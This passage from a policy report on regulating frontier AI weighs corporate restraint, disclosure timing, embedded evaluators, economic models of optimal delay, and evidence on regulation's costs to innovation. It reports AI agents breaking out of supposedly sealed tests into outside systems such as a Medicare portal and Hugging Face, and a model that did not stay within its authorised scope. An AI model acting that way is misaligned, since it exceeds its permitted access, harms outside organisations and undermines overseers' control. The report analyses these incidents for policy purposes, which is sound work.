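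Neither OpenAI nor the government noticed the intrusion at the time. OpenAI found it during a review of old training and test runs that the company began after the Hugging Face breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, shows that OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.

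OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The company later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Marles had met Sam Altman earlier in September and said Altman did not mention the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The notice was still inaccurate after the extra month of checking. The email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's public apology on 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

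The Australian government caused some of the delay in informing the public. Services Australia read the email on 11 September and confirmed the weakness on 15 September, but the prime minister's office heard only on 19 September. The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 9–13 July | 18 June |
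| OpenAI knew its models were responsible | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the organisation affected | 20–21 July | 10 September |
| Public learned of the intrusion | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 24 September, from the government |
| Public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September |
| Time from OpenAI's knowledge to its notice | About a day | At least 29 days |

OpenAI quickly admitted its role when the victim had already gone public, but took longer when nobody else knew. A company that cared mainly about its reputation would do much the same. But two cases are not enough to establish a motive, and the Medicare intrusion was one finding in a review of what OpenAI described as billions of runs.

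News reports said that by the time of the Medicare disclosure, OpenAI was promising to publicise incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, or within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. If the 12 business days had run from 12 August, Australia would have heard by 28 August. After OpenAI apologised, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the company "very constructive and open", according to Mediafax's *Compania OpenAI și-a cerut scuze public*.

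### Pauses under pressure

OpenAI has also held back several times. In August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In September it stopped training and evaluation of its most capable models that involved tool use until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Reuters, reported that OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

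Anthropic had similar trouble when its Claude models got out of supposedly sealed tests and into the systems of outside organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In August the company said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These decisions rule out the simplest version of the racing argument, that no company ever slows down alone. Gan's model predicts some restraint, but too little, and a pause of a few weeks is a weak test of that prediction. Most of the pauses also followed public embarrassment. GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that companies are willing to hold back, because OpenAI shelved a planned product over its own test results before releasing it.

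Nor were the companies free of legal pressure:

- Australian law prohibits computer intrusions, and a government taskforce was examining whether OpenAI had broken it. Officials thought this unlikely, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*.
- California could already fine large developers under SB 53 for breaking promises in their own frameworks.
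- The EU's duties on developers were also in force, although Constantin notes that they may not cover the unreleased model that OpenAI mainly blamed.
- By early October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, had opened an investigation of the leading AI companies.

No public evidence shows that any of these laws compelled a pause. But a company under investigation has reasons to be cautious that it would not have in an unregulated market, and Congress was considering stricter bills. The companies paused when they expected regulation, and they might be less careful without that threat.

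### Letting evaluators in

In September, Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, with access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI, though no law required either to do so. The two companies have since kept the pledge to different degrees.

Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the access its own risk assessors have, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish its findings without approval. Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may tell the public if it thinks a removal is unjustified. Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture is less independent, since Anthropic pays for the work and the two companies already run a joint business group.

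OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. Transluce will have six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the four will do a compliance audit, which would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

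OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whatever the reason, remaining staff may now hesitate to speak to evaluators, who depend on them to learn what to look for.

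Even a fully open company would face a technical limit on what its tests can show. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from a test about a model's behaviour in other settings. Evaluators embedded in the company can partly get around this by examining how models behave in everyday work there. They can also make the public less dependent on the company's own account. But a voluntary arrangement gives them no power to stop a dangerous project, and the company can decline to renew the arrangement.

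### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence of companies' willingness to hold back would be records of decisions they made before anyone outside was watching. At OpenAI, these would show who knew in late May that agents had reached the internet, what they thought it meant, and why testing continued. METR's proposed method for investigating incidents includes reading transcripts and interviewing employees. METR asked to analyse OpenAI's internal incidents, with Hugging Face as its example, but the first agreed assessment covers only misaligned behaviour in one large training run.

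A harder test of restraint would be a long pause by one company while its rivals continued, with outsiders confirming that it resumed only after meeting its stated conditions. If several companies did this when no new law was expected, the case for a common rule would be much weaker. It would also help to know whether OpenAI lost business customers after the Hugging Face breach and, if so, whether they left because of harm to others or only because of risks to themselves.

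Developers' competence would be easier to judge from a complete count of incidents, including harmless ones, that showed how many the developers caught before outsiders did. The public knows mainly about incidents that companies chose to disclose or that victims discovered. The measure of candour is how long a company takes to notify those affected after it discovers an incident. New York's 72-hour reporting rule takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will make it possible to compare reporting times before and after that date for the incidents it covers. If companies were already reporting such incidents within a few days, the rule will have changed little.

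## How much delay is worth how much safety

A government that thinks companies will not hold back enough on their own still has to decide how long to delay them. Delay postpones any benefits of the next models, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the danger enough. Economists and philosophers have tried to work out how much is enough. Depending on their assumptions, they conclude either that a society should stop development at once or that it should accept a one-in-three, or sometimes higher, chance of extinction.

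### A break-even calculation

Suppose a year's delay costs the world $4 trillion in benefits, and the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. If each life is worth $1 million, which is low by US economists' standards, the catastrophe would cost $8,000 trillion. The delay then breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000.

On the same terms, a catastrophe that killed a million people would cost only $1 trillion, so even preventing it with certainty would not justify a year's delay. US frontier laws count an event with just over 50 deaths as catastrophic. Only far larger disasters can justify a long delay, though that threshold may be sensible for requiring a report.

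Extinction would also prevent future people from living. If there would otherwise be 80 billion of them over the next thousand years, and each counts as much as a living person, the break-even probability falls to about 1 in 22,000.

The benefits of AI could also be much larger than $4 trillion. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AI could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would cost another $62 trillion.

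| What a year's delay forgoes | Only living people count | Future people count one-tenth | Future people count fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 trillion | 0.05% | 0.025% | 0.0045% |
| $4 trillion and 62 million lives | 0.83% | 0.41% | 0.075% |

All of these probabilities are far smaller than the 28 percentage points of danger that a common rule with at most a year's delay removes in Gan's racing model. But someone who puts the total danger at 1 in 10,000 would reject the delay in every case except the one at the top right, and would accept it there only if it removed nearly half the danger.

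### How much risk faster growth is worth

The table assumes an extra dollar is worth the same however rich people become. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) drops that assumption. It supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the US over the past 150 years, and that each year of using AI carries a 1% or 2% chance of human extinction. Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls these two risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show what the decision to use AI depends on.

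A year of life in the US is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average annual consumption. If another year of AI carries a 1% risk, the expected loss of life is worth 6% of a year's consumption. Growth adds 10%, so the extra year is worth having. At a 2% risk, the loss is 12%, which exceeds the gain from growth, and society should stop immediately.

As people get richer, they value life more highly relative to extra consumption. At the 1% risk, society should stop once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. If γ is 2 or more, well-being approaches an upper limit as consumption grows.

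| γ | Years of AI use at 1% risk a year | Consumption afterwards | Total chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

The right choice also differs between rich and poor. Under Jones's formula with γ = 2, someone who consumes half the US average values a year of life at only 2.5 times their annual consumption. That person would gain from the AI even at a 2% yearly risk, a risk the average American should refuse.

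The number of future people makes no difference in this model, although it changed the probability in the break-even calculation more than tenfold. Jones assumes that growth from AI makes every later generation richer, so future people have as much to gain as to lose. In the break-even calculation, by contrast, they lose nothing from a year's delay because the benefits still arrive. Jones's simple model also has no safety research, so society can't wait for a safer version of the technology. The results therefore apply more to a permanent ban than to a pause.

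Longer lives change the answer because extra years of life don't lose value as people get richer. Suppose everyone has a 1% chance of dying each year and AI would halve it. For someone who values each future year 1% less than the one before, this would raise the present value of their remaining life by a third, and they would accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 25% in exchange. This figure is the same for every γ because consumption has not changed. Jones likewise finds that if AI greatly reduces mortality, even cautious people may tolerate large risks.

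### Bostrom's surgery analogy

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who must decide whether and when to have a dangerous operation. The main benefit he considers is longer life. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

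Those limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. If safety research can reduce the risk, even someone who would accept a 90% chance of death might do better to wait. In Bostrom's model, about 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting, so waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a safe launch by more than roughly 2.5%.

For example, suppose the risk is 20% and each year of research removes a fifth of the remaining risk. The first year raises the chance of a safe launch from 80% to 84%, a relative increase of 5%, so waiting is worthwhile. After three years, the risk is about 10% and further delay is no longer worthwhile. If the risk had started at 5%, a year of research would have raised the chance of a safe launch only from 95% to 96%, and an immediate launch would have been better.

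In most of Bostrom's calculations, the best delay is less than ten years. When safety research progresses very slowly, an earlier launch is usually better because waiting reduces the risk very little. But if the risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it, nobody should ever launch. Most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and Bostrom finds that such people should wait longer.

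Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive just after a developer has built a powerful system, because researchers can then test that system instead of guessing from weaker models. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But like approval before release, such a pause gives no protection against a system that escapes during testing.

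Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. Counting them would favour much longer delays, since a century's wait would be small compared with all of later history. Interests also differ among people alive now, because an elderly or seriously ill person may not survive a ten-year pause that a healthy child almost certainly would.

### Learning before harm becomes irreversible

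Waiting can also reveal whether a technology is dangerous at all. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector decides when to switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. If the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses, some sectors that adopted it will be unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest secondary schools as an example, because it may be impossible to remove chatbots from schools even if they prove harmful to learning.

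Suppose one sector would gain $10 billion a year by switching to a new technology. There is a 20% chance that the technology is harmful, and if it is, a 10% chance each year that the harm emerges. The sector would then have a 50% chance of being unable to abandon the technology, at a total cost of $1.5 trillion. Multiplying the three probabilities by that cost gives an expected loss of $15 billion a year, which exceeds the gain, so the sector should wait. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is harmful. If the other figures stayed the same, the expected loss would fall below $10 billion after about five years, and the sector should then adopt the technology.

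The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where harm would be smallest. If the potential damage is large, faster technical progress eventually makes slower adoption better, partly because the damage grows with the technology's power. A fast-growing technology also brings most of its benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses little of their total value. Companies will adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage.

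Acemoglu and Lensman find that a tax set separately for each sector could correct this. If that isn't possible, a government could still do some good by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk falls. Their model is about adoption, so it gives more direct support to temporary limits on where people use AI than to limits on what companies build.

The argument for waiting no longer holds if a sector can always switch back, because it can then adopt the technology and drop it if harm emerges. The argument also depends on society learning about harms at the same rate however many people use the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, by the economist Joshua Gans, assumes instead that regulators discover harms from real-world use, in which case faster adoption is generally better because it reveals them sooner.

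Some dangers become apparent only when people use the technology, while others can appear in testing. Schools cannot learn how chatbots affect pupils without letting some pupils use them, but OpenAI's agents broke out of a test that served no customers. A government could allow early use only where it can be reversed, for instance in a few schools for a year.

### When waiting adds danger

A paused developer may still be running dangerous models. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, weighs that exposure against the benefit of research. The scenario is again an 18-month takeoff with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, but with one developer and no rivals. The value of a short pause, per month, is

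mA − w

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the total danger still ahead, and w is the monthly danger from the current model. At the start, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so a one-month pause removes about 0.117 of the 1.386. By month 16 the value of pausing is negative, because the current model is already very dangerous and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer. If the developer moves its capability researchers' compute to safety during the pause, the value stays positive for less than a month longer.

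If safety research produces nothing, m is zero and waiting can only add exposure. Gan tests a rule that cuts capability research to 7.7% of compute and reserves a quarter of compute for safety. When safety research produces nothing, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

The one exception is a pause during which computing power keeps growing, because the developer can then move through the most dangerous stages faster afterwards. In that case, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability by almost 5 points even if nobody learns anything. But Gan assumes that a given advance is equally dangerous at any speed. If sudden advances are more dangerous, the extra computing power could make the pause harmful, a possibility that Bostrom also lists.

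Proposals to pace AI often include both a ceiling on the monthly danger and a limit on delay, so that China does not overtake the US. Gan calculates whether a regulator could meet both limits. Without any safety knowledge, the final model in the scenario would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so research would have to halve the danger almost six times. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the total is about 17 months. The takeoff would last 18 months at full speed and can be delayed by at most a year, so the research has to be finished within 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes in the central case, it would take longer than that, and no rule could meet both limits.

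Gan shows that one plan works if productivity is at least 69% of that assumption. The developer does only safety research for a year. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can develop at the original pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety. The probability of catastrophe falls to 8%, but customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator could be sure that productivity was at least as high as the central assumption, a milder plan would meet the same ceiling with a loss of 4.1%.

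A regulator could also improve safety without delaying any model, by having developers shift compute from serving customers to safety research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) finds that giving up about two months' worth of services lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger starts out smaller. The developer would do more of the extra safety research early, when it protects more of what follows. For the same sacrifice, slowing capability research as well would lower the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

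This would give much less protection than a year devoted to safety, but people who fear falling behind China would find it easier to accept. If capability research already takes more than about 64% of total compute, cutting it becomes the cheaper way to free compute for safety. Gan notes that, according to one developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

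### Acting too early or too late

The California Report's "evidence dilemma" is worse if adoption is hard to reverse, because by the time legislators have enough evidence to act, companies and customers may depend on the technology too heavily to change it. Scholars often call this the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980.

Early rules can also weaken political support for later ones, because people who decide that one pause was pointless may refuse another that is needed. Bostrom adds that a badly designed early rule could fill safety researchers' time with paperwork without reducing the real danger.

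Within Gan's takeoff period, starting a pause too early gives up much less safety than starting too late. Under the central assumptions, the best option is an immediate year-long pause for safety research, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If stronger models instead make safety research three times as productive by the end, and half of any early knowledge becomes useless, the best time to start is the ninth month, but an immediate pause reduces the danger by only 3 percentage points less. In the same scenario, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months if development continues at full speed, so a legislature that waited for clear signs of danger would have little time to write a law.

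These results do not cover a pause that begins years before the takeoff, which could use up public patience while models were still fairly harmless. A legislature can reduce both mistakes by creating a power early and specifying what evidence would trigger it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are one such power.

Bostrom finds that basing the launch decision on safety tests works better than setting a fixed date, because a system that keeps passing can launch quickly and one that keeps failing gets more time. The tests in his model can identify a terrible system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. A rule triggered by similar tests would stop the worst systems but miss many dangerous ones.

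### Which inputs could be measured

No amount of evidence would settle all of the disagreement, partly because how much future people count is a moral question. The yearly chance of extinction is a factual question, but no experiment can show whether it is 1% or 2%. In Jones's model, 40 years of AI is optimal at 1% and none at 2%. Economists can estimate γ from the choices people make between money and risk, but they can't observe those choices at 55 times today's incomes.

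The case for a short delay depends more on things researchers can partly measure, most importantly how productive safety research is. Developers could record how long it takes to halve the rate of a particular failure, such as agents leaving their test environment. They could also check whether a safeguard designed for last year's model still works on this year's. Good results would not prove that the risk of catastrophe had fallen equally fast, since models may behave differently outside tests. But if safeguards stopped working with each new model, early research would protect later models much less than Gan assumes, and an early pause would be worth less.

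Incident reports could show how much danger comes from models already in use if developers also disclosed how much they ran them, since ten escapes in a thousand runs is a far higher rate than ten in a million. A hospital or bank could test whether its adoption of AI is reversible by working without its AI system for a week and seeing what failed. Researchers could also partly measure how much customers lose from a delay by comparing what they did before and after a late model arrived.

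## What regulation has cost innovation

Delay is the most visible way a safety rule can slow innovation, but there are four others. Companies spend money on compliance that they might have spent on research. Investors hold back when they cannot tell what the law will require. Some founders never launch a product, and some researchers switch to projects that the law favours. The most careful measurements come from labour law, medicines, privacy and pollution, where economists had many firms or decades of records to compare. None of those studies measures the effect of a law on frontier AI, so their relevance here depends on how similar the circumstances are.

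### Compliance as a tax on growth

French labour law becomes much stricter when a company reaches 50 employees. The company must then set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, establish a health and safety committee, and appoint a union representative. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used this threshold to test whether the extra burden discourages invention. They matched patents to the tax records of 182,347 firms that started out with 10 to 100 employees, from 1994 to 2007.

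Larger firms are generally more likely to hold patents, but the share with patents drops just below 50 employees. Firms of that size seem to avoid inventions that would make them grow past the 50-employee threshold. They might instead differ from other firms in some unrelated way, so Aghion and colleagues looked at how exporters responded when foreign demand for their products rose for reasons unrelated to the firms themselves. Among about 20,600 manufacturers, a 10% larger market increased patents by about 1.1% on average. Firms with 45 to 49 employees showed no such increase and may have patented less.

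Aghion and colleagues then fitted an economic model to these patterns. In the model, the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, which would lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the loss comes from firms innovating less once they reach a certain size, and only a little from there being fewer or smaller firms. The 5.7% depends on the model's assumptions, so it is less certain than the drop just below the threshold, which is visible in the raw data.

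Writing a safety framework costs a frontier developer about the same whether its next model earns $1 billion or $10 billion, whereas a tax on profits takes a share of the reward for every invention. If a disclosure law occupied 50 employees who each cost $500,000 a year, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend $25 million a year, or 0.125% of that revenue, before any extra cost of complying with several different state laws. The company would have slightly less money but as much reason as before to build a better model. A duty to spend a quarter of all compute on safety research would work much more like the French rules, because the burden would grow with the company.

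Early estimates of the EU AI Act's cost differed mainly in how many systems they assumed the rules would burden. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that for a typical "high-risk" system priced at about €170,000, such as software that screens job applicants, compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, or 5% to 9% of the price in total. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, put the cost to the whole European economy at €31 billion over five years. It relied on a study for the Commission in which the highest compliance cost was 17% of spending on AI.

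Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on that study, objected to this use of it. They said the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5% to 15% of the total, and only to companies that were not already doing any of the required work. If high-risk systems made up 10% of spending, a 17% cost on them would add 1.7% to total spending. Both sides based their estimates on a draft that did not yet contain duties for developers of general-purpose models, so neither figure applies to frontier developers.

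### What approval did to new medicines

Medicines provide the longest record of how much innovation is lost when products need approval before release. Until 1962 an American drug company had to show only that a new drug was safe, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had at most 180 days to refuse it. Congress then removed the time limit, required proof that the drug worked, and gave the FDA control over how companies tested drugs on patients. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

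Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, examined whether the number of new drugs would have fallen without the 1962 law. Peltzman used 15 years of data to build a model that predicted new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. For the years after 1962, it predicted about 41 a year, 25 more than companies introduced. Peltzman concluded that the law had caused the entire drop, and that patients lost much more by missing useful drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, with a net loss equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases.

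The forecast rests on only fifteen observations, and the law was not the only change. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, had just shocked the public, and drug companies might have become more cautious without a new law. Peltzman's comparison with Britain partly addresses this objection, because thalidomide harmed children mainly in Europe. The US introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971.

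The calculation leaves out drug safety, which Peltzman treated separately. Safety is the main reason for proposing that frontier models require approval, so the net loss is little evidence of whether approval would be worthwhile for them. The study is better evidence that an approval system can cut the number of new products by more than half.

The burden of approval also depends on how fast the agency works. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, on condition that it met deadlines for its decisions. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimate that the faster decisions saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs led to the loss of at most 56,000. For that upper limit, they blame the reform for every drug that companies later withdrew for safety reasons, and assume that those drugs helped nobody.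 On these figures, the gain was at least 2.5 times the loss.

The estimate averages over all types of drugs and counts only US sales, according to *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2006), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of an earlier draft. It still suggests that a good part of the cost of approval came from slow decisions, and that the FDA could decide faster without giving up its power to reject drugs. Similarly, an AI regulator with enough evaluators might finish a review in weeks that would take an understaffed one months.

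Philipson and colleagues could set an upper bound on the harm because companies can withdraw a bad drug after it has injured some patients. A frontier model that caused a catastrophe might do most of its damage before anyone could withdraw it. Waiting is also easier for AI customers, who can keep using last year's model, than for patients who have no other treatment. Both differences make delay easier to justify for frontier models than for drugs, unless the delayed model would have produced something as valuable as a cure.

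*Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines during the 2020 emergency had unprecedented net benefits. But lighter regulation can also reduce innovation. The paper finds that easing the rules on generic drugs discourages the invention of new drugs, although consumers gain more from the extra competition than they lose.

### Late releases in Europe

European customers have received several AI products late, but mostly because of privacy and competition laws rather than oversight of frontier AI developers. Google brought its Bard chatbot to the EU in July 2023, about two months after most of the world, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised questions. Apple withheld its Apple Intelligence features from iPhones in the EU until spring 2025, about five months after the American launch, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. In July 2024 Meta said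 it would not offer its upcoming multimodal models in the EU because European regulation was unpredictable. Its complaint was about the use of Europeans' data for training, which falls under privacy law.

None of these delays can be due to the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models, which took effect only in August 2025. The companies' explanations also warrant some caution, because a company that wants a law changed has a reason to blame it. The update that brought Apple Intelligence to European iPhones also added French, German and several other languages, so translation may account for part of Apple's delay.

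The June 2026 directive caused a sharper interruption in the US, cutting off foreign users of two Anthropic models even though there was no federal frontier AI statute. Companies that avoid a formal approval system may still face delays, and those delays are harder to plan for.

### Investors and uncertain rules

The best evidence on investment concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018 and carries fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in Europe and the US from January 2014 to April 2019. They found that the number of monthly deals in EU start-ups fell by 26.1% relative to the US after the law took effect, and by about 31% for start-ups that relied heavily on data, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures,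 Study Finds* (2021), a summary by the study's publisher, INFORMS.

These figures measure the gap between Europe and the US. If an investor who would have backed a company in Berlin backs one in Boston instead, Europe loses a deal and the US gains one, so the gap widens by two deals while the worldwide total stays the same. The 26.1% figure therefore probably overstates the damage to innovation as a whole, but it is relevant to a government that wants companies in its own territory. The data also end less than a year after the law came into force, and the effect was larger in the first six months than in the months that followed.

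Investors may have held back because compliance made start-ups more expensive to run, or because nobody knew how strictly each national authority would enforce the law. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* reports much smaller effects between the law's adoption in 2016 and its start in 2018 than afterward. If uncertainty alone had deterred investors, they would probably have hesitated in those two years too. But doubts about enforcement continued after 2018, so the study cannot separate the two reasons.

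Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that foreign investors in particular withdrew. They compared industries that were more and less exposed to Europe's privacy law, in Europe and the US, before and after it took effect. In the exposed European industries, financing rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by a relative 19.2%. American investors also led fewer deals. A possible reason is that distant investors find it harder to judge whether a start-up complies with local law, and rely on a European partner to judge it for them.

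After the GDPR, venture investment moved away from the regulated market, at least at first. This conflicts with a common argument for regulation, made by Abiri (2025) in the law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that investment flows towards regulated markets. Clear rules plausibly do reduce uncertainty, since a company that knows its duties can plan for them, but a new law can add uncertainty for years until courts and regulators settle what it means.

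Companies expected the first of the AI Act's high-risk rules to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported that an amending law took effect six days before that date and moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready. Firms that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to, and those that had waited gained more than a year. The postponement reduces compliance costs for now but gives companies less reason to expect the next deadline to hold. It does not cover the separate duties of frontier developers.

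The EU's main remedy for legal uncertainty is the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision and learns what the law requires. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, reports that countries with sandboxes for financial technology tended to attract more venture investment in that field. This is only a correlation, and countries that welcome new financial firms may be more likely to set up sandboxes. Sandboxes take a lot of officials' time and directly help only the companies that take part. Ahern doubts that the AI Act's version will attract many companies, because they cannot get the rules relaxed during the tests and their products are not presumed to comply afterwards.

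### Apps that nobody launched

Economists have to infer how many products a law prevents, because those products leave no record. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tries to estimate this for Google's app store, using data on 4.1 million apps from July 2016 to October 2019. It reports that about a third of the available apps left the store when the GDPR took effect, and that the number of new apps per quarter then fell by 47.2%. The paper also uses a model of the market to estimate that the law would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32%.

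The loss is that large because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed. Suppose developers launch 1,000 apps and ten become hits. If developers could foresee success, a law that halved launches would eliminate only failures, and consumers would still get all ten hits. If success were pure luck, they would get about five. The actual result was closer to the pure-luck case, since the number of apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the number of launches.

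The GDPR applies to any company that handles EU residents' data, wherever it is based, so Janßen and colleagues had no clean comparison group of unaffected apps. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, argue that the study mostly measured the effect of Google's own policies. Google had begun to remove outdated, copied and non-compliant apps, which it had not done on that scale in the store's ten years. On one day more than a month before the law took effect, the store lost 116,654 apps. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, had no similar fall, and total downloads rose by about 16% in the year to the end of 2018. Google had also changed how it reviewed and recommended apps, which might explain part of the drop in launches.

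These objections make the one-third figure an unreliable measure of the GDPR's effect. Kollnig and Binns do not deny that the law made some apps unviable, and a survey by Janßen and colleagues supports that claim. Of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey could not reach developers who had given up, so it may understate the effect. It shows that the GDPR deterred some products, but it does not measure how many or how good they would have been.

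Success is hard to predict in AI research too, but few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, so a law on frontier models is unlikely to prevent thousands of launches. Still, deterring one company that would have found a better method could matter more than losing many apps.

### Rules that redirect research

Regulation can also change what companies invent. Aghion and colleagues found that the French rules reduced only incremental patents, meaning those that later inventors rarely cited or whose text contained little that was new. A firm that expects to cross the 50-employee threshold wants a large gain to offset the extra burden, so it tries something ambitious. The 5.7% loss is therefore less serious than it sounds, because the missing inventions were minor. But Aghion and colleagues also cite an earlier study of multinational companies' subsidiaries in different countries,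 which found that strict job protection reduced radical inventions and left minor ones unaffected.

Some economists think regulation can increase innovation. According to the Porter hypothesis, which Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde set out in 1995, well-designed environmental rules push companies to find cleaner and cheaper methods, and the savings repay some or all of the cost of compliance. The weak version of the hypothesis is only that companies innovate more, while the strong version is that they also become more productive.

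The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, calls the evidence inconclusive. Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, combined 103 publications and noted little agreement on whether innovation offsets the cost of complying with environmental rules. Two later analyses looked at innovation itself. *Investigating environmental regulation effects on technological innovation* pooled 1,276 estimates from 49 studies and found almost no effect on innovation in general. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, pooled 58 papers and found a positive effect on green innovation. Both results could be true if environmental rules redirect research towards cleaner technology without adding much to the total.

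Abiri credits environmental standards with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. But researchers who worked on batteries might otherwise have invented something else, so counting only regulation's successes is as misleading as counting only the products it blocked.

A frontier law could likewise move researchers from making models more capable to making them safer. If the racing argument is right, this shift would be the law's main benefit, but customers waiting for a stronger model would count it as a loss.

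How much a law encourages innovation depends on its design. A limit on sulphur emissions rewards any company that finds a cheaper way to emit less, because inspectors can measure the sulphur. California's SB 53 sets no limit on risk, so a company that invents a better safeguard gains little under the law. The Porter hypothesis therefore supports binding safety standards more than disclosure requirements like SB 53's, but only if regulators can measure whether a model meets the standards.

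### From thousands of firms to a handful

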